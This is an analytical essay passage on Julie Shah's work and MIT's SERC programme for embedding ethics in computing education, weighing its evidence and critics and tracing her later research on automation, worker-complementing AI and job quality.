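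None of these studies followed graduates into their work. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) describes universities, including MIT, as "rushing to implement or expand such programs", and presents its experiment as an early step towards showing that the approach works. In November 2026, *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* still listed as an open question whether students who encounter ethics in a theory course reason better about it in their next technical course.

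MIT had a good opportunity to test this kind of transfer. Students who took machine learning before spring 2021 mostly missed the new labs, while later students did not. An instructor in a more advanced course could have given both groups the same design problem, without mentioning ethics, and counted how many students in each group asked who might be harmed. The pandemic would have complicated the comparison, but the result would still have been better evidence of students' habits than a satisfaction survey.

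### Industry influence and other criticisms

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at MIT's Media Lab, published one of the sharpest attacks on academic AI ethics, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, in The Intercept. Ochigame later helped write the machine learning labs. The article argued that technology companies had encouraged and funded academic work on ethics to avoid legal restrictions. Companies could accept voluntary principles, and even mild regulation requiring technical adjustments, but they opposed laws that would ban or severely limit a profitable technology. If Ochigame is right, a university that presents ethics as a matter of individual responsibility may be helping companies without intending to.

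Ochigame wrote mainly about research and policy advice, before the labs existed, so the argument needs some adapting for a classroom. Parts of SERC are open to this criticism. The college made SERC an advisor on research with no power of enforcement, and the lending exercise in the labs left out lending law. But SERC devoted one of its three focal areas to public policy, and its case studies cover subjects such as European law on AI companions. D'Ignazio, who wrote one of the first cases with Lauren Klein, asked of the phrase "social good": "which good? Whose good?" Ochigame's decision to work on the labs suggests that a severe critic of the field could still find the teaching worthwhile, though it doesn't show whether the teaching changes what companies do.

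How much harm an ethics course can prevent depends on why engineers build harmful things. Jackson thought ethical problems come about "largely because of lack of awareness". If so, a good course should prevent some of them. But he also said, of Google, that "money corrupts everything", and hoped to prepare students to resist the temptation. Awareness alone won't protect engineers whose employers profit from the harm. They also need the standing to object, colleagues who will back them, or a law to cite.

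Employers also influence students before they graduate. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, notes that when sought-after positions reward only technical skill, students learn that ethical judgement has little value. SERC has no control over job interviews, and an MIT student can spend a semester on the Ethics Protocol and then prepare for interviews that consist entirely of programming puzzles.

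Some instructors have the opposite worry, that ethics will politicise technical courses. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* answers this and similar objections by argument, but concedes that nobody has established how often the problems occur. Booth said that she and Jackson tried not to be prescriptive, which was sometimes hard because they had strong views. Jackson said that teachers can judge whether an analysis is balanced and far-reaching without agreeing with its conclusion. That is a reasonable standard for grading, but it will not satisfy critics who think that a course on surveillance should reach a verdict on it.

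### SERC since Shah's term

SERC continued under its new leaders. The Spring 2026 edition of its open course materials still includes the Software Studio assignments and the machine learning labs, along with newer case studies. The most recent include a 2025 case on attachment to AI companions and *How Generative AI Works and How It Fails*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2026) lists under summer 2025.

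SERC has also funded research through seed grants. At a symposium on 30 April 2026, grant recipients spoke about air pollution forecasting and the responsible use of computer vision, and SERC Scholars presented posters (Diehl, 2026, *The crucial human component in computing and AI*). The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg gave the keynote on the problems that arise when an algorithm hands a task over to a person.

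A panel on AI alignment included speakers from MIT, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist, asked who decides which values go into an AI system and how to allow for distortion between the user and the machine. Iason Gabriel, whose paper students could read in the machine learning course, compared a well-behaved AI system to a judge. He said a judge should have good character but still interpret the rules, and need not be the best person who ever lived. AI should likewise do what people tell it, he said, and use its character to interpret those instructions according to their moral values.

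The comparison combines two of the options in Gabriel's paper, since the system follows instructions but interprets them in light of moral values. It also makes Hadfield-Menell's first question more pressing, because a judge in a democracy interprets laws that an elected legislature can change, while a company writes most of the rules for its own AI system.

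## What Shah has said about responsible AI development

Shah has spoken more about what engineers ask before they build an AI system than about which rules it should follow. In May 2019, in MIT News' *The social implications and responsibilities of computing*, she listed economic inequality, biased data, threats to human rights and effects on the labour market among the public's concerns. A podcast host later asked her for the worst thing that could come of bringing intelligent machines into people's lives. She answered "the questions that are not asked at the beginning", which may be a shared cause of several of these problems. She said engineers design technologies without the knowledge that other disciplines could have contributed, largely because universities don't train them to use it.

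Shah was associate dean when she and Laura Major, the chief technology officer of the self-driving car company Motional, were guests on the MINDWORKS episode *Human-Robot Collaboration with Julie Shah and Laura Majors* (the title misspells Major's name). The two had recently published a book about robots.

Shah gave an example in Publishers Weekly's *Things to Come* in August 2020. When satellite navigation was new, the better it worked, the more easily drivers followed it when they shouldn't have, and some ended up in lakes and rivers. Checking that the directions are usually right won't reveal this danger, because the drivers most at risk are those who have learned to rely on them. Someone has to ask what drivers will do after a hundred correct turns, and a psychologist is more likely to think of that than a programmer.

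### When the risk is already known

Many harms have causes other than a failure to ask the right question, so Shah's account of factory deaths on the podcast is a good test of her argument. She said industrial robots kill a few people every year, often after the victim has bypassed the safety door. The worker had to keep going in to reset the robot's stock because the system didn't function properly, and a full shutdown meant a slow restart while the employer was monitoring productivity. Shah said that more training or another warning in the manual could not fully solve the problem.

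Suppose the robot needs attention six times in an eight-hour shift and each restart takes ten minutes. A worker who obeys the rule loses an hour. If the production target allows for no stoppages, the worker must either miss it or break the rule. An engineer could have discovered this by watching one shift, so the example so far supports Shah's view.

But everyone already knew the robot could kill, which is why it had a cage. The company still had to spend money on a faster restart or a more reliable supply of parts, or else lower the target. An engineer can propose any of these changes, but a manager decides whether to make them. Shah knows how tight the margins are. She said half a second can determine whether a robot makes business sense on a car assembly line.

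Training can still help engineers who don't have the power to delay a launch. An engineer who raises a problem early can often suggest a cheap solution, and one who puts the risk in writing makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody knew.

The best reply in Shah's own words is her call for "designing across these layers". She was using the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes and people get hurt when the holes line up. An engineer who can't change the production target may be able to cut the restart from ten minutes to ten seconds, so that the worker loses one minute to six stoppages instead of an hour. This is a good answer when safety and profit can be reconciled, but a much weaker one when the harmful feature is what makes the money.

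Another limit of asking early is that nobody can foresee everything. Major said on the podcast that each new generation of cockpit technology brought a spike in accidents before a steep fall. Shah has also researched ways to find blind spots in what machines have learned, which is useful for problems the designers missed.

### A doctor's ethics education for engineers

On the podcast, Shah asked what "the equivalent of a medical ethics education" would be for a practising engineer or computer scientist. Her answer was SERC's embedded teaching, which she thought would be "inescapable" if it ran through a student's four years.

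Shah wanted students to see their own professors working across fields, much as medical students learn ethics partly by watching how senior doctors treat patients. A student who watches an algorithms professor struggle with an unfamiliar social question may conclude that such questions are part of the job.

But doctors also have enforceable duties. They need a licence to practise, a licensing board can take it away, and patients can sue them for negligence. Most software engineers in the United States need no licence. Their professional societies publish codes of ethics, but an engineer expelled from one can keep writing software.

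This difference matters most when an employer wants something unethical. If a hospital manager tells a surgeon to operate without a patient's consent, the surgeon can refuse, and the manager will struggle to find a replacement because every other surgeon risks the same penalty. A manager who wants a deceptive consent screen needs only one willing programmer. Even if education led nine in ten engineers to refuse, there would be about an 88 per cent chance that at least one engineer in a team of twenty would agree, assuming they decided independently.

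Licensing every programmer would be difficult. Hundreds of people may work on one product, many of them not engineers, and people agree far less about what counts as malpractice in a recommendation algorithm than in surgery. Aviation may be a more useful comparison. Major, rather than Shah, described how the industry collects reports of near misses, including self-reported ones, and uses them to improve automation and procedures. A similar system for software would give engineers somewhere to take their concerns, though those who used it would still need protection.

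Shah's word "inescapable" is also hard to reconcile with a programme that relied on willing teachers. If students take two computing courses a year, chosen at random, and a quarter of all such courses include SERC material, about 10 per cent will graduate without encountering any, and fewer than 4 per cent will encounter it every year. The obvious remedy is to focus on courses that most students take, and Shah did mention the major machine learning classes and the early classes in algorithms and inference.

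She described the programme more modestly after she left the post. In MIT's *Building Human Capacity through Collaborative Robotics*, an interview from March 2023 or later, she said that SERC had chosen to build relationships between teachers in different fields "rather than be prescriptive". She also acknowledged that it was difficult to ask professors to change their syllabuses. This is probably her best defence of a voluntary programme, since a professor who is ordered to teach ethics may do it badly, and students will notice. However, a voluntary programme can't be guaranteed to reach everyone.

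### Values in tools, and people who are not at the table

In April 2020 Shah told Zimmerman, in *A responsible path to computing advances*, that SERC's main lessons for students included the limits of purely technical solutions and the idea that "our tools come with values incorporated in them".

Shah applied the idea about technology's limits a few months later, when Publishers Weekly asked whether robots might improve gender equality by relieving working mothers of chores. She didn't think this was guaranteed, since robots probably won't be able to do every household task and families would still have to decide who does the rest.

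On the podcast, Shah told a story about a mobile robot on a car assembly line to explain why robots need to predict what people will do. A worker steps out of position to talk to someone, and the robot stops and waits for a clear path. A delay of ten seconds can halt the whole line. The story also shows how a tool can carry values, because a schedule with no slack can make conversation an expensive fault even if nobody meant to discourage it. A better robot could find a way around the two people, or a manager could allow a few more seconds, depending on what the company thinks a working day should be like. Shah told Publishers Weekly that robots in factories may raise productivity but make jobs "less social, less interesting and varied".

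She also told Zimmerman that many people affected by a technology are "not at the table" when engineers develop it, and that SERC should build partnerships with local communities and organisations. Kaiser applied this to facial recognition bans in Cambridge and Somerville, near Boston, and suggested that "all-or-nothing solutions" might not be best.

Shah and Major's book, *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots*, published in October 2020, calls these absent people "bystanders". Bystanders share a street with a robot but haven't chosen to use it and may not know how it works. According to an MIT News article with the same title, delivery robots from local start-ups congested San Francisco's pavements in 2017 and became a hazard to older people with disabilities. Lawmakers then strictly limited the number of robots. Residents got a say through their lawmakers, but only after the robots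 had arrived.

The two engineers proposed that cities plan ahead, for example by building robot lanes like bike lanes. They also wanted robots from different manufacturers to carry a common sensor so they could detect one another, as aircraft do with collision-avoidance equipment. Shah suggested giving crossing guards batons that would signal nearby robots to pause while children crossed the street.

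The baton is the most interesting of these proposals because it lets a bystander control a machine that belongs to someone else. A city would have to decide who else could have one. A wheelchair user whose path a robot is blocking has at least as good a claim as a crossing guard, but if everyone had a baton, pranksters could stop deliveries. The common sensor would require rival companies to agree on a standard or a government to impose one, and a robot lane would take space from other uses of the street. These decisions are as much political as technical, so the proposals fit Shah's view that technology alone is not enough, though they do less to change who takes part in designing the robots.

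### From better machines to better jobs

Shah's most consistent position is that machines should extend what people can do. On the podcast she said that much of her research aimed at computing that "augments or enhances human capability rather than replacing it". She gave the example of the da Vinci surgical robot. She compared keyhole surgery to operating with chopsticks and said the robot gives surgeons "their wrists back". This lets surgeons without full training in the technique perform operations that would otherwise require open surgery. Shah (2021), in *MIT Work of the Future*, a set of slides on the Massachusetts legislature's website, similarly described innovation that would "complement and augment human potential".

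She kept this position after she left SERC and made an economic argument for it. In March 2023, in MIT News' *How automation and good jobs can co-exist*, she and Ben Armstrong, the executive director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, described "positive-sum automation". Armstrong said that factories often gain productivity from automation but lose flexibility, because it becomes more expensive to change what they make. Positive-sum automation improves both. Shah contrasted it with the habit of choosing between a person and a robot for each job. She described a factory worker who oversaw several robots and could now spend a fifth of his time thinking about improvements.

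The robots clearly extended what that worker could do. But if three people used to run the machines he now oversees, the other two need something else to do. A factory that triples each worker's output can keep everyone in the same kind of work only if it sells three times as much. Shah's answer, which MIT News quotes from the Wall Street Journal, is that companies that automate successfully end up adding workers because they fill more orders. But these companies may take some of those orders from competitors, who then cut jobs, so hiring at successful firms doesn't show that workers as a whole gain. Armstrong also said it was an open question whether jobs become better at firms that adopt robots.

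By early 2024 Shah was also stressing who benefits from new technology. In *Using Innovation to Complement Workers*, she told Manufacturing Leadership Journal that an earlier MIT task force had found that new technologies did not appear to be eliminating jobs outright, but technological progress wasn't producing widely shared prosperity. Small and medium-sized firms employ nearly half of American manufacturing workers, and robots are often out of their reach. Amazon was funding graduate students to study new technologies inside such firms.

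Shah then turned to generative AI. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Murray, in *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, reports that their team interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025. The team found that workers were increasingly supervising tasks instead of carrying them out. Some supervisory jobs, such as those of operators in nuclear power and aerospace, tend to be interesting and well paid, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less. Generative AI could likewise produce skilled jobs in interpreting and troubleshooting, or tedious ones in checking what a machine has written.

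Armstrong and Shah concluded that whether AI leads to better jobs is "up to employers". This is the main change in Shah's emphasis. As associate dean, she wanted to change what engineers ask when they design a technology, whereas this argument is mostly about the companies that use it. It partly meets the objection about commercial pressure, because it addresses people who have the power to decide. But it relies on employers seeing that better jobs are in their interest, and an employer who profits from dull, badly paid checking may not. Armstrong and Shah wrote that public policy could make good practices easier for organisations to adopt.

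They also kept the idea that the people affected should take part. The most mature AI projects often needed support and feedback from experts close to the work. Shah had already co-written a paper on giving employees a say, *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI* (Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024).

A newer element is accountability for AI output. Murray reports that the researchers wanted organisations to hold people responsible for it, to give them a reason to learn the material and catch errors. This risks repeating the problem of the factory door. If a careful check takes five minutes and an employer expects 150 documents a day, checking them all would take twelve and a half hours. The worker would have to skip some checks, and would get the blame when an error got through.

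Google helped fund the study, and a conclusion that gives employers most of the responsibility is convenient for a company that sells AI. But Armstrong and Shah also expected technology providers to act, such as by designing interfaces that help workers understand what a system is doing. They thought it was too early to fully evaluate forecasts of rapid job losses or of AI that could do almost any job as well as a person. The study's interviews ended in 2025, and AI systems have improved considerably since then. Shah does not discuss catastrophic risk or slowing AI development in any of her own interviews cited here. The podcast's host, not Shah, made the remark about "worrying crazy about Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

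Her current job at Lila Sciences may test her views on automation. She said on the podcast that "you never truly want to make something that operates independently", because every machine works within a larger system of people. Lila Sciences' *What is Lila?* advertises a system that "executes the entire scientific method autonomously", from forming hypotheses to running experiments and learning from the results. The company also says it gives scientists the platform they need for breakthroughs. A laboratory that runs experiments overnight could give its scientists more time to think, or its owner could employ fewer of them.
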